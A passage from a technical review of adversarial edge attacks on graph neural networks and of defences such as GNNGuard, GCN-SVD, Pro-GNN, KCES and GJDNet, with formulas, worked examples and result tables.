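where the sum runs over $u$'s neighbours and $n_u$ is the number of them with non-zero similarity. If a node has three neighbours with similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, they receive weights of 0.45, 0.225 and 0.075, and the node itself receives 0.25. An equal average would give each of the four a weight of 0.25, so the least similar neighbour loses 70% of its influence.

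A learned function of $\alpha_{uv}$ and $\alpha_{vu}$ then decides whether to remove the edge altogether. The two weights differ because each node divides by the similarities in its own neighbourhood. Removing many edges between one layer and the next can make training unstable, so GNNGuard mixes the new weights with those of the previous layer:

$$\omega^k_{uv}=\beta\,\omega^{k-1}_{uv}+(1-\beta)\,\hat\alpha^k_{uv},$$

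where $\hat\alpha^k_{uv}$ is the weight after pruning in layer $k$ and the network learns $\beta$. If $\beta=0.5$, an edge with a weight of 0.4 in the first layer still has 0.2 in the second after GNNGuard prunes it there.

Zhang and Zitnik attacked 40 correctly classified nodes per graph with Nettack, using a budget equal to each target's degree. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a GCN with different defences. The two graphs not used so far are ogbn-arxiv, a large network of computer science papers, and a network of proteins labelled by the diseases they may cause.

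| Graph | No attack | No defence | GCN-Jaccard | GCN-SVD | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.6 | 25.0 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 70.5 |
| Citeseer | 72.1 | 17.5 | 43.5 | 61.5 | 72.0 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 66.7 | 23.5 | 30.5 | 37.0 | 42.5 |
| Disease proteins | 68.2 | 21.5 | 34.0 | 39.5 | 43.0 |

Across these graphs and five types of network, GNNGuard's average lead over the best other defence was 15.3 points. Zhang and Zitnik's claim that it restores accuracy to about the level without an attack holds at most for Citeseer in this table. The first column also appears to cover the whole test set, whereas the attacks targeted only nodes that the network had previously classified correctly.

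GNNGuard raised a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 53.1% to 72.9% when Metattack changed 25% of the edges, but only from 77.1% to 77.6% when it changed 5%. On ogbn-arxiv under Nettack, similarity weights and memory without pruning raised accuracy from 23.5% to 35.0%, and pruning added another 7.5 points. Removing the memory from the full method lowered accuracy by 2 points.

### Differences between predictions

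Two papers on one topic can use different words, so a defender may prefer to compare the classes that a network predicts for them. Gu, Li and Chen (2022), in *Are All Edges Necessary?*, tested several criteria within one procedure. One of them trains a GCN and measures how far apart its class probabilities are at the two ends of each edge, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions:

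$$\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{q_k}+\sum_k q_k\ln\frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

With two classes, the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) give a divergence of 0.08, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) give 3.5. The defence deletes edges with large divergences. Because the attack has also damaged the GCN that makes the predictions, one version deletes a few edges, retrains the GCN and scores the remaining edges again.

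After Metattack changed 25% of the edges in Cora-ML, an undefended GCN reached 56.2% accuracy. Deleting edges below a fixed Jaccard threshold raised this only to 58.7%, while deleting a fixed percentage of the least similar edges raised it to 67.2%. The divergence criterion gave 73.9% with a threshold and 70.0% with a percentage. Gu and colleagues chose that threshold for this particular graph, which a defender could not easily do in practice, so 70.0% is the fairer figure, and it still beats the best feature-similarity result by 2.8 points.

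### KCES and kernel complexity

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, ranked edges by their effect on a quantity that appears in a bound on the network's test error. Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, revised the theory and added larger tests. The method blends each node's features with those of its neighbours once and scales the result $\tilde{x}_i$ to length 1. It then fills a matrix $H$ with a similarity for every pair of nodes, derived from the behaviour of a very wide two-layer network:

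$$H_{ij}=\frac{c_{ij}\,(\pi-\arccos c_{ij})}{2\pi},\qquad c_{ij}=\tilde{x}_i^\top\tilde{x}_j.$$

Given a list of numerical labels $y$, the graph kernel complexity is

$$\mathrm{GKC}=\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{N}.$$

The complexity is high when nodes with different labels look alike, because a network then has difficulty separating them. KCES clusters the blended features and uses the cluster numbers in place of the true labels. It scores each edge by the absolute change in complexity when that edge is removed. Before training the classifier, it deletes a chosen share of the edges, starting with the highest scores.

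In a graph of two nodes whose blended features have a cosine of 0, the complexity is 4 whatever their labels. If an edge raises the cosine to 0.5, the complexity rises to 6 when the labels are 1 and −1, but falls to 3 when both are 1. The edge's score is the absolute value of this change, so it is 2 in the harmful case and 1 in the helpful one. The score therefore cannot distinguish a large benefit from an equally large harm, whereas a signed score would.

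The bound doesn't resolve this. Under the paper's assumptions, the test error after removing an edge is at most

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{GKC}}+\sqrt{\text{edge score}}$$

plus a small term. A higher score makes this guarantee weaker, so the bound gives no reason to delete high-scoring edges. The first version nevertheless described these edges as detrimental. In the revision, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that high-scoring edges in a clean graph need not be harmful and rest the case for deleting them on experiments.

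In those experiments, Metattack shifted the edge scores on Cora and Pubmed upwards, and deleting the highest-scoring edges from the attacked graphs preserved or improved accuracy. Deleting random edges did worse and deleting the lowest-scoring edges did worst, although the first version also reported that both could help once more than half the edges were gone. The table gives accuracy in per cent after Metattack changed up to 25% of the edges.

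| Graph | GCN | GCN-SVD | Pro-GNN | GCN-Jaccard | GNNGuard | KCES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 53.12 | 61.92 | 63.37 | 75.28 | 70.77 | 82.99 |
| Citeseer | 57.64 | 66.29 | 66.33 | 70.14 | 64.75 | 71.86 |
| Polblogs | 63.09 | 81.28 | 65.23 | – | – | 82.72 |
| Pubmed | 46.08 | 82.75 | 72.08 | 84.22 | 83.37 | 86.45 |

Jia and colleagues also tested Nettack, random changes, DICE and a variant of projected gradient descent. KCES was the most accurate method in most settings, but its lead was small on Cora with random changes, where it reached 79.67% and Pro-GNN reached 79.58%. On ogbn-arxiv, with 10% of the edges changed by an attack designed for large graphs, KCES reached 58.62%, compared with 69.32% on the clean graph.

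The size of the lead is a reason for some caution. The accuracy of an undefended GCN on Pubmed falls to 46% here but only to 75.5% in Jin and colleagues' experiments, which used an approximation of Metattack. The table therefore isn't comparable with earlier ones. Jia and colleagues used validation nodes to choose what share of edges to delete, from 10% to 90%. When they varied the number of clusters on Cora under the same attack, accuracy stayed between 79.9% and 81.3%, which is stable but below the 83.0% in the main comparison.

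Jia and colleagues removed 25% of the edges on Cora and 75% on Pubmed to show how deletion changes the scores. After a 25% attack on Cora, deleting a quarter of the edges would remove at least 317 genuine ones, even if all the false edges were among those deleted. On Pubmed, deleting three quarters would leave each node with at most 1.4 neighbours on average. Accuracy on Pubmed can still remain high because the features alone are informative. Jin and colleagues' GCN reached 84.14% there without edges.

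### Pruning by robustness evaluation

Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, uses a trained network to find edges that make it unstable. The method first trains a GCN and takes each node's representation from the hidden layer. It builds a second graph that joins each node to the nodes with the most similar representations. It then compares the input graph's Laplacian $L_X$ with the second graph's, $L_Y$, through the largest eigenvalues $\zeta_i$ and eigenvectors $v_i$ of $L_Y^+L_X$, where $L_Y^+$ is a generalised inverse. The score of an edge between $p$ and $q$ is

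$$\mathrm{Spade}(p,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{s}\zeta_i\,\bigl(v_i(p)-v_i(q)\bigr)^2.$$

A large $\zeta_i$ corresponds to a pattern whose values differ between connected nodes in the input graph but hardly differ between nodes with similar representations. If the network has separated the classes well, such a pattern is nearly constant within each class and changes sharply between classes. Edges between classes therefore get high scores, so the criterion again targets links between groups.

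Wang deleted the 20% of Citeseer's edges with the highest scores, which lowered accuracy on the clean graph from 68.4% to 66.2%. The attack then connected correctly classified test nodes to the most similar nodes of other classes, and could add at most 678 edges. With all 678 added, accuracy was 66.2% on the original graph and 66.3% on the pruned one. When the attack increased the number of edges by 10%, accuracy was 67.0% on the original graph and 65.9% on the pruned one.

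This is weak support for the method. The attack came after the pruning, so the defence could not delete any false edges. At best, the result shows that a network trained on fewer edges depends on them less. Wang doesn't compare the pruning with deleting 20% of the edges at random. The attack was also mild, possibly because a neighbour with a similar representation changes the blend very little. The reported accuracies are the best that each network reached on the test nodes during training, so a difference of 0.1 points is meaningless.

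### The conflict between low rank and sparsity

None of the pruning scores above uses the singular values of the adjacency matrix, and deleting edges can move a graph away from low rank. This happens in the clean eight-node graph if every node keeps its self-loop.

| Edges kept | Number of edges | Singular values | Rank | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All edges within the two groups | 12 | 4 (twice) | 2 | 8 |
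| One edge per node, forming four pairs | 4 | 2 (four times) | 4 | 8 |
| None | 0 | 1 (eight times) | 8 | 8 |

The sparsest graph has the highest possible rank, because every row of its adjacency matrix is different. Its nuclear norm is unchanged, so a penalty on that norm would not penalize the loss of the communities. Truncating the singular values lowers the rank but replaces zeros in the matrix with nonzero values. Jia and colleagues measured memory use on Pubmed and found that GCN-SVD used 6,266 megabytes, GCN-Jaccard 1,490, and an undefended GCN 1,484.

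Sparsity and low rank conflict when the defender deletes genuine edges. Deleting the false edge from the attacked eight-node graph makes it sparser and also lowers its rank from 4 back to 2. A defence that identified false edges perfectly would therefore improve both properties and would not need to handle rank separately.

Gu and colleagues tested a way to use low rank without losing sparsity. They compute the low-rank approximation, use it only to score the edges already in the graph, and delete those with low scores. In the attacked eight-node graph, the false edge scores 0.45 and every genuine edge at least 0.98, so a threshold of 0.5 recovers the clean graph exactly. On real graphs without attacks, however, this criterion lowered accuracy from 83.35% to 78.47% on Cora, from 86.39% to 83.72% on Cora-ML and from 71.15% to 70.02% on Citeseer, while the Jaccard criterion lowered it by less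 than a percentage point on each. Gu and colleagues rejected the low-rank criterion for that reason, despite its relatively high robustness. A likely cause of the lower accuracy is that the approximation also weakens the genuine edges of nodes with few neighbours.

### Useful edges between dissimilar nodes

A neighbour from the same class can add a great deal to a paper's blended features if it uses different words, whereas one with exactly the same words adds nothing. Suppose a paper on neural networks uses none of the words typical of its class but cites one that uses many of them, and the two share no other words. Their Jaccard score is 0, and deleting the citation removes the best evidence about the first paper's topic. On the heterophilous graphs discussed later, where most edges join nodes of different classes, a similarity criterion can delete much of the useful structure.

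Losing an edge matters most to nodes with few edges. If a defence deletes a node's only edge, the GCN has to classify the node from its own features alone, which is much less accurate on Cora. Gu and colleagues therefore tried two safeguards, one that never leaves a node without neighbours and one that keeps the whole graph connected. When a Jaccard threshold was used to prune the clean Cora-ML graph, the second safeguard raised accuracy from 85.4% to 86.1%, close to the 86.2% without pruning.

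Under a 25% Metattack, however, keeping the graph connected lowered the accuracy of percentage-based Jaccard pruning from 67.2% to 57.8%, barely above the accuracy with no defence. Connecting Cora-ML's 2,810 nodes takes 2,809 edges, and some of those the safeguard keeps may be false. The rule for choosing which edges to keep may also reduce accuracy. According to Gu and colleagues, the safeguard builds the connected graph with the lowest total weight and gives each suspicious edge a weight of one plus its similarity score, so among suspicious edges it favours those with the lowest similarity.

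Similarity also fails in the other direction, because nodes of different classes can share features. The strongest attacks that Mujkanovic and colleagues designed against GCN-Jaccard used node pairs with non-zero Jaccard scores, and these pairs belonged to different classes as often as the pairs used in attacks on an undefended GCN.

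## What happens when the attacker knows the defence

Nettack and Metattack tend to join dissimilar nodes from different communities because such edges do a lot of damage to an undefended GCN, and nothing in either attack discourages them. Once a defence removes these edges, an informed attacker will look for others.

Suppose that a defence first applies a filter $g$ to the graph and then a network $f$. A transfer attack ignores $g$ and chooses the edges that do most damage to an ordinary GCN. An adaptive attack instead maximises

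$$\ell_{\text{attack}}\left(f(g(\tilde{A}),X),y\right),$$

so it spends nothing on edges that the filter would delete. This leaves fewer edges to choose from, but usually still far more than the attacker needs. Cora has about 3.1 million pairs of unconnected nodes. If a filter blocked 99% of them, an attacker with a 5% budget would still have about 31,000 candidates for 253 changes. A regularity in the edges that one attack chose is therefore no limit on what other attacks can do. The strength of a defence depends on how harmful the remaining candidates are, and only a search among them can show that.

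### Adaptive attacks on seven defences

Mujkanovic and colleagues carried out this search for seven defences. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and chose from each category before running any experiments, favouring highly cited methods with public code. They then designed attacks for each chosen defence, assuming that the attacker knows the graph, the defence and the trained weights.

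| Defence | How it works | Main changes to the attack |
|---|---|---|
| GCN-Jaccard | Deletes edges between dissimilar nodes | Consider only edges that the filter keeps |
| GCN-SVD | Uses a low-rank approximation of the graph | Weight each edge by how well it survives |
| Pro-GNN | Learns a cleaned graph | Attack several trained copies and leave out the nuclear norm |
| GNNGuard | Gives similar neighbours more weight | Compute gradients even for edges below the similarity threshold |
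| RGCN | Represents nodes by probability distributions and gives uncertain features less weight | Enlarge a constant that keeps the calculation stable |
| GRAND | Trains on copies of the graph with some nodes' features removed at random | Fix the randomness and start from a graph that misled Pro-GNN |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the average over neighbours with an approximate median | Measure distances to all nodes, so that missing edges also have gradients |

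Mujkanovic and colleagues ran the experiments on Citeseer and a graph they call Cora ML, which has the same numbers of nodes and edges as the Cora graph in the earlier table. They used five random splits, each with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They tuned each defence and the undefended GCN to be as robust as possible at the same clean accuracy.

Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. Targeted attacks had 120 targets per split, each with 1 to 25 neighbours, and a budget of up to twice the target's number of neighbours. Mujkanovic and colleagues compared these attacks with ones computed on an ordinary GCN. In the global tests, they used the strongest of several such GCN attacks at every budget, which made the comparison harder than in most earlier papers.

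To avoid depending on one budget, they summarised each global result by an area:

$$\int_0^{b_0}\left(c(b)-a_{\text{MLP}}\right)db.$$

Here $c(b)$ is the accuracy under the strongest attack found with budget $b$, $a_{\text{MLP}}$ is the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges, and $b_0$ is the budget at which the two are equal. Beyond $b_0$ the defender would do better to ignore the edges. The area is rescaled so that 0% corresponds to ignoring the edges and 100% to perfect accuracy. A defence that gives up a lot of accuracy on the clean graph therefore scores badly even if attacks barely affect it. For targeted attacks, the measure is the ordinary area under the curve.

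These scores were 40% lower on average under adaptive attacks than under transferred ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 85% of the comparisons. If accuracy falls linearly with the number of edge changes, an adaptive attacker needs 40% fewer changes to cancel the benefit of having the graph.

Almost half the defences were less robust than the tuned GCN, and most of the others were about as robust. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC, neither of which tries to make the graph low-rank, kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their original papers reported. Models with higher accuracy on the clean graph also tended to be more robust, so sacrificing clean accuracy, as some defences do, did not improve robustness here.

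These scores are upper limits, because a better attack could lower them further. This is also true of the GCN, but researchers have spent years improving attacks on it, while the attacks on the defences were new. The defences may therefore compare even less well than the results suggest. The results were similar in a larger test on ogbn-arxiv, which has about 170,000 nodes, although that test used only one random seed. A filter similar to GCN-Jaccard helped against a transferred attack, but against an adaptive attack it did slightly worse than no defence.

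### Why GCN-SVD failed worst

GCN-SVD did by far the worst. Its accuracy on Cora ML fell to 24% under global poisoning with 2.5% of the edges changed, and to 9% under global evasion with 5% changed. Guessing at random among seven classes would give about 14%.

An attack computed on an ordinary GCN wastes much of its budget on edges that truncation removes. An adaptive attack has to know which edges truncation keeps, but the gradients of a singular value decomposition are too unstable to reveal this directly. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore approximated the effect of the defence on a change $E$ to the graph:

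$$(A+E)_r\approx A_r+E\circ W,\qquad W_{ij}=\tfrac12\left(P_{ii}+P_{jj}\right).$$

Here $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $P$ projects onto the leading components, as in the survival formula derived earlier. Their version is simpler because it assumes the attack leaves the leading singular vectors unchanged, which they found to be roughly true. They used the approximation only to find the edges and measured the damage on the complete defence.

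$P_{ii}$ is 1 for a hub whose neighbours have no other edges, if truncation keeps the hub's components. Truncation is more likely to keep those of larger hubs, since a hub with 100 such neighbours produces two singular values of 10, while one with four produces two of 2. If $P_{ii}$ is 0.02 for an ordinary node, $W$ is 0.02 for an edge between two ordinary nodes, 0.51 for an edge from an ordinary node to such a hub, and 1 for an edge between two such hubs. The strongest attacks on GCN-SVD did connect nodes of very high degree, whereas the global attacks on other defences favoured nodes with few neighbours.

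This explains why the false edges survive, but not fully why they do so much damage. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest that GCN-SVD is especially sensitive to changes around high-degree nodes. A likely reason is that a two-layer GCN passes a change at such a node on to all its neighbours, while truncation has already weakened many of the genuine edges that would otherwise outweigh the change. Even a simple attack that chooses all its changes from a single gradient worked well against GCN-SVD, though it was weak against every other defence.

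The filter had some effect. Attacks on GCN-SVD joined more nodes of the same class than attacks on a GCN did, which suggests that truncation removed some of the edges between classes. However, enough harmful edges remained for the attacks to succeed.

With 7.5% of the edges changed, attacks on GCN-SVD disturbed the graph's leading singular values more, and the trailing ones less, than attacks on an undefended GCN did. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that effective attacks on an undefended GCN can also act on the leading values. The observation behind GCN-SVD, that attacks on a GCN mainly change the trailing values, therefore doesn't hold for all such attacks.

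Entezari and colleagues argued that a defender would notice an attack on the leading components. Mujkanovic and colleagues reply that a defender without the clean graph has nothing to compare the attacked one with. Their attacks also change only whole edges, within an ordinary budget, whereas LowBlow produces a dense matrix of fractional changes and still does less damage.

### What the attack on Pro-GNN required

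The first working attack on GCN-Jaccard took about half an hour to develop, and the one on GCN-SVD took three days. Attacking Pro-GNN took more trial and error because its learned graph depends on the whole course of training.

Mujkanovic and colleagues first attacked a trained copy of Pro-GNN with projected gradient descent, then trained a new copy on the altered graph. The attack worked only if both copies started from the same random seed, which a real attacker would not know. To get around this, they trained several copies with different seeds and attacked a randomly chosen one at each step. The resulting changes to the graph were harmful whatever the seed.

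They also attacked the training process, using projected gradient descent on Metattack's gradients. The search tended to stall, so they started it from a graph that had already misled an ordinary GCN. Random restarts helped when projected gradient descent found no damaging changes. The attack needed all these measures to succeed.

In both approaches, they left out the nuclear norm while searching for edges and restored it for the final test. For the trained copies, they report that leaving it out did not weaken the attack. This is notable because the nuclear norm was the most useful single penalty when Jin and colleagues tested Pro-GNN against Metattack. An attacker apparently doesn't need to account for the low-rank penalty to defeat the defence. Proving that the penalty gives no protection would still require adaptive attacks on Pro-GNN with and without it.

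The altered graphs that worked against Pro-GNN also worked well against several other defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them is not robust, but one that passes may still fail against an attack designed for it. GCN-SVD, for example, would partly pass if the collection left out the graphs designed to attack it.

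### Attackers who do not know the defence

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, by Ngo and colleagues, studies a more limited attacker, who has the training data and labels but doesn't know which model the defender uses. The attacker uses a substitute model to compute changes to the graph and hopes they also work against the defender's model. The study covers six graphs, seven attacks and nine defended models, including GCN-Jaccard, GNNGuard and GARNET but not GCN-SVD or Pro-GNN.

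Ngo and colleagues ran more than 453,000 experiments, each a single training run. About 78% of these runs were for choosing the models' settings, a step that many earlier comparisons skipped. On all but the largest graph, they used five random splits and three runs per split. Each run had 50 targets that the model initially classified correctly, including the 10 with the most neighbours and the 10 with the fewest. The attacker could make one to five changes per target.

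With one changed edge on Cora, the strongest evasion attack misled a GCN on 32.1% of the targets, while no evasion attack misled GNNGuard on more than 8.4%. For poisoning, the highest rates were 33.5% for the GCN and 10.3% for GNNGuard. The next table gives the percentage of targets misled by one change after training, averaged over the seven attacks. The GCN row is calculated from the results for the separate attacks. RUNG is a newer defence designed to resist outliers when combining neighbours. Squirrel and Chameleon are the heterophilous graphs.

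| Model | Cora | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 26.7 | 38.9 | 36.9 |
| RGCN | 26.8 | 26.3 | 25.0 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 20.8 | – | – |
| GARNET | 18.9 | 13.0 | 13.7 |
| RUNG | 18.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| GRAND | 16.3 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| GNNGuard | 7.4 | 31.4 | 0.0 |

GARNET, the only defence here based on the leading components, gives moderate protection. But attacks with five changes misled it on an average of 45% of the targets across the three citation networks, compared with 18% for GNNGuard and 51% for GCN-Jaccard.

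The choice of attack matters much more on the heterophilous graphs. On Squirrel, the strongest evasion attack misled the GCN on 69.9% of targets with a single change, while Nettack, which is among the best attacks on citation networks, misled it on only 1.9%. On Chameleon the figures were 62.4% and 3.1%. Every evasion attack misled RUNG on less than 3% of targets in both graphs, but the strongest poisoning attacks misled it on 20.5% in Squirrel and 16.4% in Chameleon.

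GNNGuard's perfect score on Chameleon has a simple explanation. It deleted every edge, so no change to the edges could affect its predictions. The test counts only targets that the model classified correctly before the attack, and a model that ignores the graph always scores zero on it, however inaccurate it is. The area used by Mujkanovic and colleagues would give such a model no credit. (GNNGuard's result on Squirrel also needs caution, because the benchmark lists exactly the same average and standard deviation for evasion and poisoning.)

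For the same reason, low attack success rates on the heterophilous graphs don't necessarily mean that a defence makes good use of those graphs. An appendix to the benchmark makes the opposite mistake by treating a fall in the success rate against GRAND as a loss of robustness. The rate fell from 19.1% on the citation networks to 3.3% on the heterophilous graphs, which means that fewer attacks succeeded.

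The simplest attack in the study picks edges at random, guided by node degrees and features. It was the most successful attack in 19 of 45 evasion settings with defended models on the citation networks. An attack that is stronger against a GCN is therefore not necessarily stronger when transferred to a defended model, and low success rates may partly reflect poor transfer.

### Which attacker to assume

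The two studies tested GNNGuard in different ways, so their results do not necessarily conflict. Mujkanovic and colleagues looked for the worst result that a given number of changes can produce, and they do not count GNNGuard among the defences that kept an advantage over a GCN. Ngo and colleagues measured how often existing attacks succeed without knowledge of the defence, and GNNGuard was the most robust defence on Cora in their benchmark. A defence can do well on this second measure because its filter happens to block the edges that those attacks tend to add.

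The studies also give attackers different budgets. In the benchmark, attacks succeeded on only 5% to 28% of the best-connected targets, even without a defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that well-connected nodes were no safer than others when the budget grew with the number of neighbours. Adding 50 false edges to a node with 50 neighbours is as dangerous as adding one to a node with a single neighbour.

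It is reasonable to assume an uninformed attacker when a defender wants to estimate the damage from likely attacks. Someone who creates false links in a social network will rarely know the classifier's weights or the whole graph. A defence that stops common attacks has practical value, even if a specialist could defeat it. Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge that transfer attacks are relevant to security, since a real attacker is unlikely to know everything.

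One reason to consider adaptive attackers is that defences are public and secrecy may not last. Attacking a defence's filter can also require much less than full access to the model. The weights $W$ used against GCN-SVD depend only on the graph and $r$, and the scores used by GCN-Jaccard depend only on the node features. An attacker who has the data and guesses the method can compute both without seeing the trained network.

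Research on images gives another reason to test defences with attacks designed for them. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that such adaptive attacks defeated ten methods for detecting altered images and, later, seven of nine published defences. Adaptive attacks are the relevant test of a claim that a method is robust, rather than only resistant to certain existing attacks.

Ngo and colleagues included one attack that optimises its changes directly against the defended model, and they report only marginal differences from the version that uses a substitute model. This is weak evidence against the need for adaptive attacks, because they explicitly leave out attacks designed to bypass a defence's main mechanism, and the work on GCN-SVD shows that following a defence's own gradients may not be enough to defeat it.

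### Guarantees from random edge deletions

Testing a model with attacks can show that it is vulnerable, but not that it is safe. A certificate can show safety because it proves that no attack within a stated budget changes a given prediction.

Randomised smoothing creates many random variations of a graph, classifies a node in each and takes the majority vote. If the correct class wins by a large enough margin, a few deliberate changes cannot overturn the result, because the random changes often hide them. Bojchevski and colleagues adapted this method to sparse data in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020).

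Ordinary noise changes edges and missing edges with the same probability, so in a sparse graph it would add far more edges than it deletes. With a probability of 1%, it would delete about 51 of Cora's 5,069 edges and add almost 31,000. Sparsity-aware noise deletes each edge with probability $p_-$ and adds each missing edge with a much smaller probability $p_+$. With $p_-=0.4$ and $p_+=0.0001$, it would delete about 2,030 edges and add about 310, so the graph would stay sparse.

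A short calculation shows what this can guarantee when $p_+$ is small enough to ignore. Let $p$ be the share of variations of the clean graph in which the correct class wins. If the attacker adds $k$ edges, the noise deletes all of them with probability $p_-^{\,k}$. What remains is then a random variation of the clean graph. The correct class therefore keeps a share of at least

$$p\,p_-^{\,k}.$$

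If the attacker deletes $k$ edges, the resulting variations are the same as those in which the noise deletes these edges from the clean graph. They make up a share $p_-^{\,k}$ of the clean graph's variations. Even if all the classifier's errors fall among them, the correct class keeps a share of at least

$$1-\frac{1-p}{p_-^{\,k}}.$$

The prediction is safe as long as this share is above one half. With $p=0.95$ and $p_-=0.8$, the guarantee covers any ten deletions but only two additions, the kind of change attackers use most. Even if every variation were classified correctly, the guarantee would cover at most three additions.

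Raising $p_-$ strengthens the guarantee against additions but leaves less of the graph to learn from. At $p_-=0.8$, a node in Cora keeps only 0.8 of its 4.1 neighbours on average, so the classifier has to rely mostly on the node's own features. This approach, too, gains some of its robustness by using the graph less.

The amount of computation needed for the certificate doesn't depend on the size of the graph, although the network still has to classify all the random variations. The method uses sparsity but not low rank, and it covers changes made after training but not poisoning.

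### Exact verification of small networks

Smoothing changes the classifier and may fail to certify a prediction that is safe. Exact verification keeps the original network and determines whether any permitted change alters its prediction. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) introduced Roblight, a tool that makes the search practical for small networks. Roblight marks every edge that the attacker may change as unknown. It first tests the graph closest to the original that fits the edges decided so far. If the network misclassifies the node in that graph, the prediction is not safe. Otherwise, Roblight calculates the lowest and highest values that each node's features could take. If the predicted class wins even in the worst case within these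 limits, the prediction is safe. If neither step gives an answer, Roblight picks one unknown edge and repeats both steps, once with the edge present and once with it absent.

The limits can take the attacker's budget into account. Suppose a node adds up the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from its neighbours and the attacker may delete two edges. At least three values remain, so the sum cannot fall below 6. Without the budget, the lower limit would be 0. In practice this refinement saved little time. Storing earlier calculations and starting with edges near the target helped much more.

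Lu and colleagues tested four-layer networks on Cora, Citeseer and three small heterophilous graphs. Earlier tools had not worked consistently beyond three layers. They used budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 deletions and limited each case to 300 seconds. For networks that average over neighbours, Roblight solved all 10,832 cases on Cora, while the best earlier tool that supported these networks solved 7,473.

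It can also find exactly how many deletions each prediction tolerates. The table gives the results for the averaging network on Cora, with a limit of 600 seconds per node.

| Deletions tolerated | Nodes |
|---|---|
| Any number | 1,422 |
| 0 | 535 |
| 1 | 356 |
| 2 | 212 |
| 3 | 97 |
| 4 | 47 |
| 5 to 10 | 37 |
| Not solved in time | 2 |

A single deletion can change the prediction for 20% of the nodes, while no set of deletions can change it for 53%. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because the experiment gives every citation a direction and uses only incoming edges. Nodes have two of these on average, and a node with none is automatically safe from deletions. A prediction that never changes also counts towards the 53% even if it is wrong. Across all five graphs, the largest exact limit was 11 deletions.

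Sparsity makes these calculations feasible for deletions, since only the existing edges within a few steps of a node matter. It doesn't help with additions, because almost every missing edge is a candidate. The node classification experiments cover only deletions. Lu and colleagues allowed both additions and deletions when classifying whole graphs, but those graphs averaged only 18 or 33 nodes and the attacker could make at most five changes.

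GCN-SVD would be harder to verify this way. Changing one edge can alter every entry of the low-rank approximation, so Roblight could no longer limit its calculations to the part of the graph near the target.

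## Graphs and attacks that the assumptions do not cover

Even a non-adaptive attacker, who hasn't studied the defence, can get around it when its assumptions don't hold. The clean graph may mostly connect unlike nodes, the attacker may choose changes that fit the graph's structure, or the attack may alter node features instead of edges.

### Low rank without homophily

Take eight nodes in two groups of four again, but now with every possible edge between the groups, none inside them, and no self-loops:

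$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&J\\J&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This graph is completely heterophilous, but its rank is 2 and its non-zero singular values are 4 and 4, the same as for two separate groups. Low rank only requires nodes of a class to have the same neighbours, not to be neighbours of one another.

The most obvious false edge here is one inside a group. If an attacker joins nodes 1 and 2, the singular values become 4.29, 3.79, 1 and 0.49. Truncating to rank 2 gives the false edge a weight of 0.38 and the genuine edges weights between 0.98 and 1.01. The low-rank assumption therefore works about as well as it did for a crossing edge in the homophilous graph.

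Feature smoothness fails completely. Suppose each node has one feature, equal to 1 in the first group and −1 in the second. A GCN can still separate the groups, because node 1's blended value is −0.6 and the network can learn that a negative blend means the first group. The false edge weakens this signal to −0.40. But Pro-GNN's smoothness term, with strength $\lambda=2$, roughly halves the weight of every genuine edge and leaves the false edge at full weight. GCN-Jaccard would make the same mistake if the two groups had no words in common.

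How a defence picks its leading components also matters. The component that separates the groups has eigenvalue −4, while the one with eigenvalue 4 has the same value at every node. Truncation by singular value keeps both, but a defence that keeps only the largest eigenvalues would lose the component that separates the groups. GARNET selects components in this way and still did well on Chameleon and Squirrel, so real heterophilous graphs are evidently less extreme than this example.

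Zhu and colleagues proved that damaging edge changes lower homophily in homophilous graphs. In heterophilous graphs, they found that whether a damaging attack raises or lowers homophily depends on the nodes' degrees.

### GJDNet

In *GJDNet*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the feature similarity of connected nodes before and after attacks. They report that attacks tend to reverse a graph's existing pattern by adding edges between dissimilar nodes in homophilous graphs and between similar nodes in heterophilous ones. They observed this in the attacks they tested but did not prove that it holds for all attacks.

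GJDNet projects the node features into three spaces and measures the similarity between each node and its neighbours in each space. It removes neighbours whose similarity is too far above or below the mean for that node. If a node's neighbours have similarities of 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.9, the mean is 0.34, and a tolerance of 0.5 removes only the last neighbour. GNNGuard would have given that neighbour the most weight. Because GJDNet blends neighbours separately in each space, a false neighbour that passes the filter may distort only part of a node's representation. Training also pulls each class into a compact ball, and GJDNet can leave a node unclassified if it lies outside every ball.

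The table gives percentage accuracy before and after the Min-Max attack changed 25% of the edges. Min-Max is a global attack designed to maximise the classification error. Cora and Pubmed are homophilous, and the other four graphs are heterophilous. The first three heterophilous graphs consist of linked university web pages and have at most 251 nodes each.

| Graph | GCN | GCN-SVD | GCN-Jaccard | GJDNet |
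|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.3 → 73.9 | 82.7 → 74.1 | 83.7 → 74.2 | 85.6 → 77.7 |
| Pubmed | 85.9 → 62.5 | 85.7 → 62.9 | 86.1 → 62.7 | 88.2 → 68.0 |
| Cornell | 34.2 → 30.1 | 35.4 → 31.1 | 43.5 → 34.9 | 55.0 → 46.5 |
| Texas | 46.4 → 41.6 | 49.4 → 41.7 | 55.0 → 44.9 | 66.7 → 60.5 |
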